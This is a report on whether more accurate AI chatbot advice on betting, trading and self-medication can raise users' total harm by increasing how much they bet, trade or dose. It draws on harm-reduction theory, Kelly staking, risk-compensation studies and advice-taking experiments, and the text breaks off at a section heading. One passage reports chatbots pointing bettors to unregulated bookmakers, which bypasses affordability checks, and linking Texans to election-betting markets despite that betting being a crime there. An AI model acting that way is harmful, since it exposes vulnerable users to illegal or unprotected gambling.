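# When Accurate AI Advice Does More Harm Than Poor Advice: Betting, Trading and Self-Medication

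## What does it mean for good advice to do more harm than bad advice?

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which team to back, which share to buy or how many tablets to take, and the chatbots answer many of these questions. Developers train the models to be helpful, and they consider accuracy a large part of helpfulness. In betting, trading and self-medication, however, people take risks based on the answers, and how much risk they take may depend on how good the answer seems. A better answer can make each bet, trade or dose less harmful and still leave someone worse off, if it leads them to bet, trade or medicate much more.

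This report is about harm to users themselves. Requests for help harming other people, such as by fixing a match or poisoning a relative, raise different problems.

### One bettor, three answers

Suppose a man called Martin bets on football most Saturdays. Without advice, he stakes £20 on the evening's matches and loses an average of 10p per pound staked. One Saturday he asks a chatbot for the night's best bets.

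If the model's tips are useless, Martin notices that it has recommended a striker who has been injured since August and a match that finished the day before. He closes the window and bets his usual £20. If the tips are accurate, the model has the right line-ups, its probabilities are close to correct, and it picks the bets with the best prices. Martin checks a few against what he knows, finds them sound and stakes £60. If the model refuses to give tips, he goes to a tipster (a person or service that recommends bets) and stakes £30 on picks that lose 15p in the pound.

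| What Martin does | Stake | Average loss per £1 | Average loss that night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, or ignores useless tips | £20 | 10p | £2.00 |
| Believes useless tips and follows them | £60 | 15p | £9.00 |
| Follows accurate tips at his usual stake | £20 | 5p | £1.00 |
| Follows accurate tips and stakes more | £60 | 5p | £3.00 |
| Meets a refusal and goes to a tipster | £30 | 15p | £4.50 |
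| Meets a refusal and goes to bed | £0 | – | £0.00 |

The figures are invented, and other figures would change the order. They help distinguish comparisons that are easy to confuse.

Accurate advice does more harm than inaccurate advice here, costing Martin £3 rather than £2, but only because he recognised that the bad tips were bad. If he had believed them, he would have lost £9. So the claim that good advice can do more harm than bad always depends partly on how often people recognise bad advice.

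Comparing advice with no advice is different from comparing good advice with bad. In the table, never asking costs Martin the same as ignoring useless tips. In practice, never asking might cost him less, because even a useless answer can remind him of a bet he would otherwise have skipped. A company deciding whether its product should give tips at all needs to compare giving tips with giving none, and the accuracy of rival tips does not help with that.

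The effect of a refusal depends on where Martin goes next. He may go to bed, or he may try another chatbot. The Racing Post's *How ChatGPT and AI chatbots help punters to bypass affordability checks* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all gave guidance on finding unregulated bookmakers. He also may not get a refusal at all. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) tested how chatbots handle questions about election betting, which is a crime in Texas. All the leading providers' chatbots replied with direct links to prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

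So on the same night, the accurate tips can be worse for Martin than tips he ignores, but better than a refusal that sends him to the tipster.

Advice is *competent* when it is accurate and suited to the question asked, whatever the user then does with it, so the good tips are still competent despite the £60 stake. *Reliance* is how far a person acts on advice in place of his own judgement or another source. It becomes *overreliance* when he follows wrong advice or hands over a decision he should have kept, such as how much of the rent he can afford to lose. *Exposure* is how much of the risky activity he does, counting both the number of bets and their size. *Harm per unit* is the average damage from one unit of exposure, here the pence lost per pound staked, and *total harm* is exposure multiplied by harm per unit.

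Reliance and exposure often rise together, but not always. A bettor who follows a model's advice on every decision relies on it completely, but his exposure falls to zero on a Saturday when the advice is not to bet.

### What a bet, a trade and a dose cost

Bookmakers in much of the world quote decimal odds, the number by which they multiply a winning stake. A £10 bet at odds of 2 returns £20, of which £10 is profit. The *expected value* of a bet is its average result over many repetitions. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) illustrates fair odds with a bet at odds of 2 on an event that happens half the time. For each pound staked, the bettor gains £1 half the time and loses £1 half the time, so the expected value is zero.

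Bookmakers do not usually offer fair odds. One divided by the odds gives the probability that the odds imply, and across all the outcomes of a match these implied probabilities normally add up to more than 1. In an example from *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020), the odds on the two outcomes are 3 and 1.4. The implied probabilities are about 0.33 and 0.71, which make roughly 1.05. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) defines the *bookmaker's margin* as the excess over 1, divided by the whole sum:

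margin = (1/3 + 1/1.4 − 1) / (1/3 + 1/1.4) ≈ 0.045

A bettor who backs either side at these odds loses about 4.5p per pound on average if the odds are in proportion to the true chances, but sometimes they are not. If the outcome priced at 3 has a 40% chance, a £1 bet on it is what gamblers call a value bet, because it returns £1.20 on average.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that the models of that spring and summer could not reliably beat the odds. *KellyBench* (2026) had models bet through the 2023/24 English Premier League season, five times each. Every model lost money on average, with mean returns from −7.9% for GPT-5.4 down to −89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Those returns reflect both the quality of the picks and the size of the stakes, and in 6 of the 25 runs the model finished with nothing. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) set four frontier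 models against a bookmaker over 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none could beat the market, but they differed sharply in betting discipline. On this evidence, competent betting advice mostly means advice that loses money more slowly or advice not to bet. Stronger models may do better, but until one reliably beats the odds, every extra pound staked adds to the expected loss.

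Unlike a bettor, someone who buys and holds a broad spread of shares does not face a built-in loss, because share prices have tended to rise over long periods. But a trader pays a cost on each trade, and the total grows with *turnover*, the amount he buys and sells in a period relative to the size of his account. Suppose he has £1,000 and each trade costs 0.2% of its value. If he makes trades worth fifty times the account in one year, he pays £100, a tenth of his money, whether or not his ideas were any good.

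*Leverage* means trading with borrowed money, or through contracts that have the same effect. With £1,000 of his own and leverage of ten to one, the trader holds a position of £10,000. A 5% fall then costs him half his money, and a 10% fall costs him all of it. His exposure can grow tenfold without any extra trades. The trading idea may be equally accurate at either size, and the user often picks the size.

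Self-medication means treating oneself with a drug or other substance without a clinician's direction. It ranges from over-the-counter painkillers and supplements, through leftover antibiotics and prescription drugs bought online without a prescription, to illegal drugs taken for pain, anxiety or sleeplessness. Exposure here is the number and size of doses.

Harm from drugs is harder to count than harm from bets, partly because harm per unit is not constant. Many drugs are fairly safe up to some dose and dangerous beyond it. Paracetamol (acetaminophen), for example, is in many cold remedies as well as in plain tablets, so people can double their dose without knowing, and an overdose can destroy the liver. A dose can also do good. If accurate guidance leads someone to treat a migraine he would otherwise have endured, his exposure has risen, but he may well be better off. A person who treats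 himself successfully for a while may also see a doctor too late, and a count of tablets would not include that harm.

### Who asks, and who gets hurt

In June 2026, 51% of American adults used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on the same survey, reports that 34% of adults used them for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. None of the eight purposes is specific to unprescribed or illegal drugs, so the figure for treatments is the closest to self-medication. Regular use is also growing. In a June poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

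Fewer people ask AI about money, and fewer still act on what they learn. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. Only 3% of all adults trusted it "a great deal". In Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, 11% of adults had researched investment options with AI and 5% had made a specific investment because of it. AI use is higher among people who already invest. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) surveyed 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries and found that 19% used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier.

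YouGov found that 16% of British bettors had used AI in the past year to help with a gambling decision, including 33% of those aged 18 to 34 and 4% of those over 55. "Gambling decision" is broad enough to include choosing a bookmaker, but 31% of bettors said they would use AI for tips or predictions.

Most of these people will suffer little harm. A *user prone to harm* is someone who is more likely than most to be hurt by the activity because of addiction, crisis, age or poor control of risk. Whether a model can recognise such a user from a conversation is a separate and difficult question.

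The Problem Gambling Severity Index, an established measure for betting, has nine questions about behaviour and consequences. A score of 8 or more is the usual mark of problem gambling. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain (Annual Report 2025)*, which covered 20,775 adults, 2.4% scored that high and another 3.5% scored between 3 and 7. A common warning sign is chasing, or betting more to win back losses. Blockport's *Online sports betting hits 27%; 60% of bettors chased losses* reports that 60% of Americans with online betting accounts had done this. The figure comes from the poll behind Siena Research Institute's *American Sports Fanship Survey* (2026), in which 85% of bettors said they bet because they thought they could make money, a belief that a good tip appeals to.

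Traders are prone to harm if they have little savings, use leverage, or wrongly believe that someone will cover their losses. For *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, and 32% wrongly expected access to compensation if the advice went wrong. Yet 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, so ignorance of that risk does not explain much of these views.

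With drugs, the dangers include other medicines, existing illness, dependence, mental crisis and having no one to catch a mistake. In a poll that ended in early March, KFF (2026) found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health later saw a professional. Among people under 30 who used AI for health, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These users have the fewest checks on a wrong answer and the fewest places to go if the AI refuses to answer.

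### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that accuracy raises harm by making people rely on the advice more. People who trust accurate answers do more and check less, and their exposure grows faster than the harm from each bet, trade or dose falls. Part of this is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because an activity has become safer or seems so. The finance professor Pawan Jain makes a related argument in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*. He argues that users lose confidence and go to a professional sooner when a chatbot fails obviously, but carry on alone long past the point where they needed help when its answer is fluent and wrong. Jain is writing about fluency rather than accuracy, but his argument applies to both, because someone using a model that is right nineteen times out of twenty has little reason to look hard at the twentieth answer.

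Something similar may happen in betting. In *How AI is rewiring modern sports betting* (Isaacs, 2025), the marketing scholar Sash Vaid and his student Audrey Zhu say that bettors who use algorithms to look for value bets gain a sense of control and come to believe they can outsmart the odds, while the operators keep the advantage. Leger's *Sports Betting Gets Smarter as Fans Turn to AI* (2026) reports a correlation consistent with this. Among Canadians who regularly bet with AI, 16% to 17% planned to use prediction markets for the season's big events, compared with 2% or less of bettors who did not use AI. But keen bettors may simply be more likely to use both AI and prediction markets, and the survey can't show whether the advice had any effect.

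The opposite prediction is that accuracy lowers harm. On this view, how much people bet, trade or self-medicate depends mainly on things that advice barely affects, such as payday, habit, pain or craving, so reducing the harm per bet, trade or dose reduces total harm by about the same proportion. Competent answers also include reasons to do less, such as the bookmaker's margin, the cost of frequent trading and the maximum daily dose. And people do not reliably recognize bad advice. Jain cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from a chatbot. Those losses are self-reported, and accurate advice can lose money too, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that users ignore poor answers.

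For Martin, the dividing line between the two predictions is a stake of £40. At a loss of 5p in the pound, the accurate tips would then cost him £2, the same amount he would have lost without them. If accuracy raises harm, enough bettors like him will stake more than that for their extra losses to outweigh the savings of those who stake less.

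## Under what conditions would better advice raise total harm?

Martin's dividing line of £40 is one case of a rule that comes from drug policy. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), by the psychologist Robert MacCoun, separated three ways to limit the damage from drugs and other risky behaviour. Fewer people can do it, those who do it can do it less, or each occasion can do less damage. Ten years later, in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (2008), MacCoun and Karin Martin wrote this as a multiplication:

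total harm = average harm per dose × number of users × amount each user takes

The last two terms together make up exposure, so the formula shortens to the one used for Martin's bets: total harm = exposure × harm per unit. Marlatt's *Harm Reduction Come As You Are* quotes a public health working group that used the same two-part version and pointed out that policy had focused on how much people use and neglected the harm per use.

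The longer form shows that exposure can grow in two ways. Good tips may lead Martin to stake more, and may bring in people who never used to bet. National Academies Press' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on safer tobacco products, warns that the multiplied terms may not be independent. If a habit seems less dangerous, more people may start it, fewer may stop, and some who had stopped may go back.

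### The break-even rule

If better advice makes exposure *a* times as large and divides harm per unit of exposure by *b*, total harm becomes *a*/*b* times what it was. Total harm therefore rises only if exposure grows by a larger factor than harm per unit falls (*a* > *b*).

A bettor who stakes £20 on tips that lose 25% of stakes loses £5 on average. If he switches to tips that lose 5%, his loss per pound falls to a fifth, and the same stake loses him £1. The better tips cost him more in total only if he stakes over £100, more than five times his old stake.

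A small improvement is much easier to cancel. If the average loss falls from 10p to 9p per pound staked, a rise in stakes of about 11% brings total losses back to where they were. The average loss per pound is in effect the price of betting, and when a price falls, people spend more in total only if the amount they buy grows by a larger factor than the price drops.

If harm per unit rises with exposure, a smaller increase in exposure is enough to cancel the benefit of better advice. Someone who would miss a night out after losing £20 may be unable to pay the rent after losing £400. If harm grows with the square of the stake, for example, a bettor cancels a fivefold improvement by staking about 2.2 times as much, since 2.2 squared is roughly 5.

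Average harm can also fall while a few people suffer much more. MacCoun and Karin Martin point out that most drug users take little and a few take a great deal, so harm falls disproportionately on the heaviest users. Imagine 100 bettors who each stake £20 and lose 10p per pound staked, for a total loss of £200. Better tips halve the loss per pound. Ninety-five bettors keep staking £20 and now lose £1 each, but five raise their stakes to £200 and lose £10 each, five times as much as before. The group's total loss still falls to £145.

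### How a bettor can go broke on winning tips

A person can lose nearly everything by following advice that beats the odds, even though each extra pound staked brings a gain on average.

Suppose a model's tips win 55% of the time at even odds (decimal odds of 2), so each pound staked earns 10p on average. A bettor starts with a *bankroll* of £1,000 and stakes the same share, *f*, of his current bankroll on every bet. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If *f* is 30%, one win and one loss leave him with 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of what he had, a 9% loss.

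Because the results multiply, it is easiest to follow their logarithms. The average growth per bet is

g(*f*) = 0.55 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 ln(1 − *f*)

and after 100 bets the typical bettor, the one in the middle of the range, has £1,000 × e^(100*g*). The table compares this with tips that are no better than a coin flip, also at odds of 2.

| Share of bankroll on each bet | Coin-flip tips | Tips that win 55% |
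|---|---|---|
| 2% | £980 | £1,197 |
| 10% | £605 | £1,650 |
| 30% | £9 | £198 |

A distrustful user who stakes 2% on worthless tips keeps £980, while a trusting user who stakes 30% on excellent tips typically ends up with about £200. The average for trusting users is about £19,200 because a few very lucky bettors win enormous sums, but roughly seven in ten finish with less than they started with.

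In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out which share makes a bankroll grow fastest. For the 55% tips, growth peaks where 0.55/(1 + *f*) equals 0.45/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.10. For a bet with probability *p* of winning and decimal odds *o*, the *Kelly criterion* is

*f* = (*p* × *o* − 1) / (*o* − 1)

Staking more than the Kelly share adds risk and slows growth, and at about twice that share growth stops. If a tip doesn't beat the odds, the formula gives zero or less, so the right stake is nothing. This would have been true of tips from the models that failed to beat the bookmakers in the 2026 tests.

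The formula gives the right stake only if the probability entered is accurate. A bettor who believes that the 55% tips win 65% of the time will calculate a stake of 30% (2 × 0.65 − 1), which puts him in the bottom row of the table. His method is correct, but he has overrated a good adviser by ten percentage points. This is one reason cautious bettors often stake half the Kelly share. With the 55% tips, that still turns £1,000 into about £1,455 and leaves room for error.

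### Why better information should not hurt a rational user

A well-known theorem seems to rule all this out. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by asking whether one is a scrambled version of another. For instance, adding enough random errors to the 55% tips turns them into coin-flip tips. Blackwell proved that a person who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the original as with the scrambled version, whatever he wants and whatever he believed beforehand. This is because he could always scramble the original himself, or ignore it.

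The bettor, for example, does not have to stake 30%. With the 55% tips he can stake 10%, 2% or nothing, and at each of these stakes he does at least as well as he would with the coin-flip tips. Better tips leave him poorer only if he chooses a worse stake because of them.

Blackwell's result is about utility, though, and a rational person can accept more harm in exchange for something he values more. Cawley and Dragone (2023), in *Harm Reduction*, show how with a model of a far-sighted user of an addictive product, such as cigarettes, who is offered a less harmful substitute, such as vaping. The user weighs the pleasure against the price, future addiction and damage to health. If the user takes up the substitute, the long-run result depends on how addictive it is:

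- If it is mildly addictive, the user smokes less and total damage to health falls.
- If it is moderately addictive, the user smokes less, but the damage from the substitute outweighs the benefit.
- If it is highly addictive, it feeds the craving for cigarettes too, so smoking and total damage both rise.

Any use of the substitute adds harm for people who previously abstained, because they weren't smoking and so had nothing to cut back. Cawley and Dragone also find that smoking can rise at first even when the user eventually quits, so an early study could lead to the wrong conclusion.

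Their model is about products rather than advice, but it shows that higher total harm doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. Martin may lose £3 instead of £2 and think the more exciting evening was worth the extra pound. To claim that better advice left him worse off, one has to show that something went wrong besides the larger loss.

Better advice may raise total harm when people have poor self-control. Martin might decide at breakfast to stake £20, then see a convincing tip that evening and stake £60. Cawley and Dragone extend their model to a person who plans sensibly but finds it hard to resist temptation, and show that such a person may want policies that help him stick to his plan. In 2000, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that someone who expects to overindulge later can gain by turning down free information about how harmful the activity is. For example, a smoker who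 overestimates the danger may be better off if no one corrects him.

False beliefs can cause the same harm without any weakness of will, as with the bettor who mistakes 55% for 65%. Unlike Blackwell's rational user, real users often don't know how reliable each source is. They can also be wrong about the consequences, like the young investors who expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

The third possibility is that other people bear some of the harm. If Martin's partner shares the rent, Martin can be better off by his own standards while the household is worse off. This is common with drugs. MacCoun and Karin Martin describe a list of nearly 50 types of drug-related harm, none of which falls only on the user.

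Fixing one flaw can make things worse while another remains. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may not help. Our distrustful bettor has worthless tips, and he would stake far too much on any tips he believed in. Because his tips are worthless, he doesn't believe them, and so he doesn't overbet. If someone fixes only the tips, he can end up with £198 instead of £980. Something similar can happen with checking. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model, people put in less effort when the AI they work with is better.

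However, second-best theory only removes the guarantee that better advice helps, without creating a presumption against it. In every row of the table the better tips leave the bettor richer, and if someone also corrected his staking, he would have £1,650. Whether more accurate advice hurts real people therefore depends on how much their behaviour changes, which is an empirical question.

### What people did when cars became safer

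Researchers have looked for risk compensation among people who use condoms, bicycle helmets and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Some of the best measurements come from the debate about cars, which has run for more than fifty years.

We can compare the findings by their *offset*, the share of the expected benefit that people's changed behaviour cancels. If a device should prevent 100 deaths and prevents 60, the offset is 40%. At 100% the device makes no difference, and above 100% it does net harm. Likewise, better advice raises total harm only when the offset exceeds 100%. Martin's offset is 200%, because the accurate tips should have saved him £1 and instead cost him an extra £1.

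The economist Sam Peltzman published the most famous estimate in 1975. In the 1960s the US government had begun to require new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared this with the actual number. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding more accidents but less harmful ones, with no net change in driver deaths. Robertson (1977), a critic, says Peltzman found that the rules saved people inside cars but that extra deaths among people outside them cancelled the gain. In both accounts the offset is about 100%. National Academies Press reports that Peltzman found an offset of more than 100%, which is a stronger claim than he makes in the interview.

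Most later studies found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman now calls the 1975 research "a primitive piece of work", but says critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

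Seat belt laws offer a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduces deaths, though by less than the government's estimate. They found no significant support for the theory that people drive less carefully when they wear a belt. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9%. If belted drivers had become less careful, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. The main results show no such rise, although a few alternative versions of the analysis do.

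Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are less reassured. They point out that seat belts reduce deaths by roughly 40 to 60% in crash tests and studies of crash reports, but by around 10% or less in studies of whole states. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore changes in driving and look only at crashes, which leaves out the crashes drivers avoided.

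Part of the gap, however, arises because the higher figures measure the effect of wearing a belt, while many of the lower ones measure the effect of passing a law. Suppose a law persuades another 20% of people to buckle up, and a belt prevents 45% of deaths. Deaths would then fall by only about 10%, even if nobody drove any differently. Compared with that, a fall of 5 to 9% implies an offset of between 10 and 50%, some of which may be due to the most dangerous drivers ignoring the law.

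Still, Maheshri and Winston are right that a crash test can't measure how people drive once they feel safer. Likewise, a benchmark that grades betting tips one at a time can measure harm per pound staked but not how much people will stake.

Some studies do find that riskier driving cancels the whole benefit of safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and an earlier study cited by National Academies Press estimated that airbags cut deaths by 14 to 26%. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safer cars did not change the number of driver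 casualties in Formula One between 1963 and 1973. Racing drivers are an extreme case, because their job is to use any added safety to go faster.

Winston and colleagues also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get the devices. Hoy (2023) argues that anyone valuing a safety technology has to separate its effect on users from differences in who adopts it. The Canadian survey of people who bet with AI has the same problem.

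The pattern is similar outside cars. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the protection from helmets probably outweighs any change in how people ride. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had testers ask pedestrians in Paris for directions, with and without a mask. Across more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the tester wore a mask. The researchers calculated that even if a mask only halved the risk of infection and people came 15 centimetres closer, the reduced distance would offset only part of the mask's protection.

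Their laboratory experiment helps explain why people moved at all. In virtual reality, 64 participants approached masked characters 12 to 18% more closely on average. The more a participant thought the mask reduced the risk, the closer they came, and those who thought it made no difference showed no clear change. So the effect depends on how much safer people believe they are. Similarly, the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, quoted by National Academies Press, observed that safety measures drivers can't see produce no measurable change in behaviour.

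Evans also distinguished measures that soften a crash from those that improve how a car performs, such as better brakes, which drivers are likely to use to go faster. The idea is older than Peltzman's study. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) reproduces a late-1930s argument that drivers soon learn how quickly better brakes stop the car, and then leave the same relative margin as before. Good betting tips are more like better brakes than a padded dashboard, because they improve what the bettor is trying to do and he can see them working. The offset for tips could therefore be larger than for seat belts, although the car studies can't show whether it exceeds 100%.

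A simulation provides a clear example of an offset above 100%. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* modelled a circumcision programme that would prevent 11,200 HIV infections over twenty years. If condom use fell by ten percentage points among the newly circumcised men, the programme would prevent about 10% fewer infections. If condom use also fell among the many men with traditional foreskin cuts, who get no new protection from the programme, it would lead to 4,120 extra infections. Betting advice could spread false confidence in the same way if people hear that one chatbot gives excellent tips and start staking more on the advice of a worse one.

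## Does people's trust in an adviser follow how accurate the adviser is?

Useless tips cost Martin less than accurate ones only because he could tell they were useless. If most people can do the same, a poor chatbot has much less influence than a good one on how much its users stake. But if trust depends mainly on things other than accuracy, a poor chatbot can have almost as much influence as a good one, and its users lose more per bet.

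Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They also note that a person who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will perform well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. They call reliance *appropriate* when people can tell the difference and act on it.

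### How experimenters measure reliance

Most experiments on advice use the *judge–advisor system*, which the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant, called the judge, estimates something, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far the judge moves towards the adviser, as a share of the gap between them:

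weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Martin gives the home team a 40% chance of winning, a chatbot says 60%, and he settles on 46%. The weight he gave the advice is (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely.

When judge and adviser are equally well informed, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 is usually best, because averaging two estimates cancels some of the error in each. Most people give it less. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the early experiments and identified this as one of the main findings. In pooled results from about 17,000 participants, the average weight was 0.39. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the habit *egocentric discounting*. One explanation is that people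 know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. The habit may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring it from everyday life, where trusting too much can end very badly.

Describing an adviser as good or poor changes the weight people give its advice less than one might expect. The weight averages 0.48 when the experimenter presents the adviser as good, 0.37 when the description is neutral and 0.32 when it suggests poor advice. So even people with reason to think the advice is poor move about a third of the way from their own estimate towards it. More accurate advice gets more weight on average, but researchers could score accuracy for only about a third of the results, too few to separate its effect from that of the adviser's reputation.

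Trust also depends on the type of question. When people know nothing about the adviser's quality, they give the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 on uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Betting tips and trading ideas concern uncertain questions.

### Difficulty, price and confidence

In *Receiving other people's advice*, Yaniv (2004) found that more knowledgeable people discount advice more, so a beginner is likely to rely on a tip more than an experienced bettor. Gino and Moore (2007) found that people give too much weight to advice on hard tasks and too little to advice on easy ones.

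People also rely more on advice they have paid for. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked 73 students to date events in American history, with a bonus for each answer within ten years of the truth. The students could then see another student's answers, free for one set of 15 questions and for $4 for another set. On average, they gave paid advice a weight of 0.72 and free advice a weight of 0.46, although the quality was the same. Only 56% bought the paid advice, and they may have been the ones who wanted it most, so a second experiment gave 88 people both kinds without a choice. The weights were 0.62 for paid advice and 0.42 for free advice. Gino's explanation is that people don't want to waste money they have spent on advice.

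There is reason for some caution about these numbers. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigators found research misconduct in four papers she had co-authored, according to UW–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher*. The 2008 paper, which Gino wrote alone, is not one of the four, but she has not added a statement about its data to Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, the page where she could do so. Two earlier experiments by other researchers also found that people use advice more when they pay for it. But in both, the advice came from experts, so participants may have used it because they thought it was good.

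People are drawn to confident advisers even when the advisers' accuracy doesn't justify it. Dan Ariely describes an experiment in which Don Moore paid volunteers to guess people's weights from photographs. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who estimated the percentage chance that the weight fell within different ranges. A cautious adviser might spread the percentages over several ranges, while a confident one put most of them on a single range. Buyers preferred the most confident advisers, even when they knew those advisers had not been particularly accurate.

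The weight of advice doesn't measure changes in confidence, which could matter a great deal to a bettor. If Martin thinks the home team has a 60% chance of winning and the chatbot agrees, his estimate stays the same and the weight can't be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero. But he may now feel much surer of his estimate. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* separates changes in people's best guess from changes in their confidence, and examines how advice can make overconfidence worse. A bettor who used to stake half the Kelly share in case he was wrong might start to stake all of it.

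### Paying for predictions of a coin flip

People can come to trust an adviser who has no skill after a run of lucky predictions. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) had 378 students, 177 in Thailand and 201 in Singapore, bet on five coin flips. To rule out trickery, the students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped in each round. Each student started with 100 tokens in Thailand or 300 in Singapore, had to bet at least 10 per round, and got back double the stake for a correct call.

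The experimenters taped five numbered envelopes to each desk, each containing a prediction for one round. A student could pay 10 tokens to open the envelope before betting. Students who didn't pay opened it for free after the flip, so everyone could see whether each prediction was right.

The experimenters had given about half the students a prediction of heads in each round and the rest a prediction of tails. About half the predictions were therefore right whichever way the coin landed, and about half of the students with a perfect record kept it in the next round. Two correct predictions in a row were seen by 92 students, three by 48 and four by 23. The British magician Derren Brown had used the same method on television in 2008 to give one person a series of winning racing tips.

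Most students were sceptical at first. Only 55 bought the first prediction, and the main analysis excludes them. Among the rest, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the next one, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions bought the fifth. Students who had seen both correct and wrong predictions bought only about 1 to 4% of the time. Demand also rose, to 17%, after four wrong predictions in a row, perhaps because an adviser who is always wrong would be as useful as one who is always right.

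Between 72 and 89% of buyers bet in line with the prediction, depending on the round. In the last three rounds they also staked roughly 27 to 51% more than non-buyers, although the round-four difference was not statistically significant. Students who did well on a probability test were just as susceptible as the others.

Since luck determined who saw a perfect run, the run must have caused the extra buying. The evidence on stakes is weaker, because students chose whether to buy, and those who like predictions may also like larger bets. The 43% figure also comes from 23 people at most. Some of them may have suspected that the experimenters had a trick, which would make buying reasonable. But when the Singapore students explained their purchases, those who had received four correct predictions mostly just cited that record.

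The coin flips were fair bets, but against a bookmaker's margin the larger stakes would have cost these students money on average.

In *When Transparency Fails* (2024), Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore, with two changes. About half the students saw a diagram of how the experimenters had split the predictions, so they knew that some people would see a perfect run by luck. About half, including some who saw the diagram, got the prediction by donating 10 points to the charity CARE International instead of paying the experimenters. The table shows how many took the next prediction after a perfect run.

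| Group | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, no explanation | 27% | 36% |
| Paid, saw the explanation | 12% | 16% |
| Donated, no explanation | 68% | 90% |
| Donated, saw the explanation | 32% | 46% |

Only 44 students saw four correct predictions, so each figure in the last column comes from roughly ten people. The explanation cut demand by about half whether students paid or donated. But demand was much higher among donors, and a run of correct predictions still affected them after they saw the explanation. Among students who saw the explanation, three correct predictions raised donations by about 24 percentage points and had no measurable effect on purchases. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that donors hoped a good deed would keep their luck going. People also enjoy giving, but that alone doesn't explain why they gave more after a run.

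The students in both experiments knew that coin flips are random, but this did not protect them. Understanding how someone with no skill can produce a perfect record helped more. Explaining to bettors how many tipsters will have a winning month by luck may therefore help them more than warning them that football is unpredictable. Fraudulent tipsters use split predictions too.

### From algorithm aversion to chatbots

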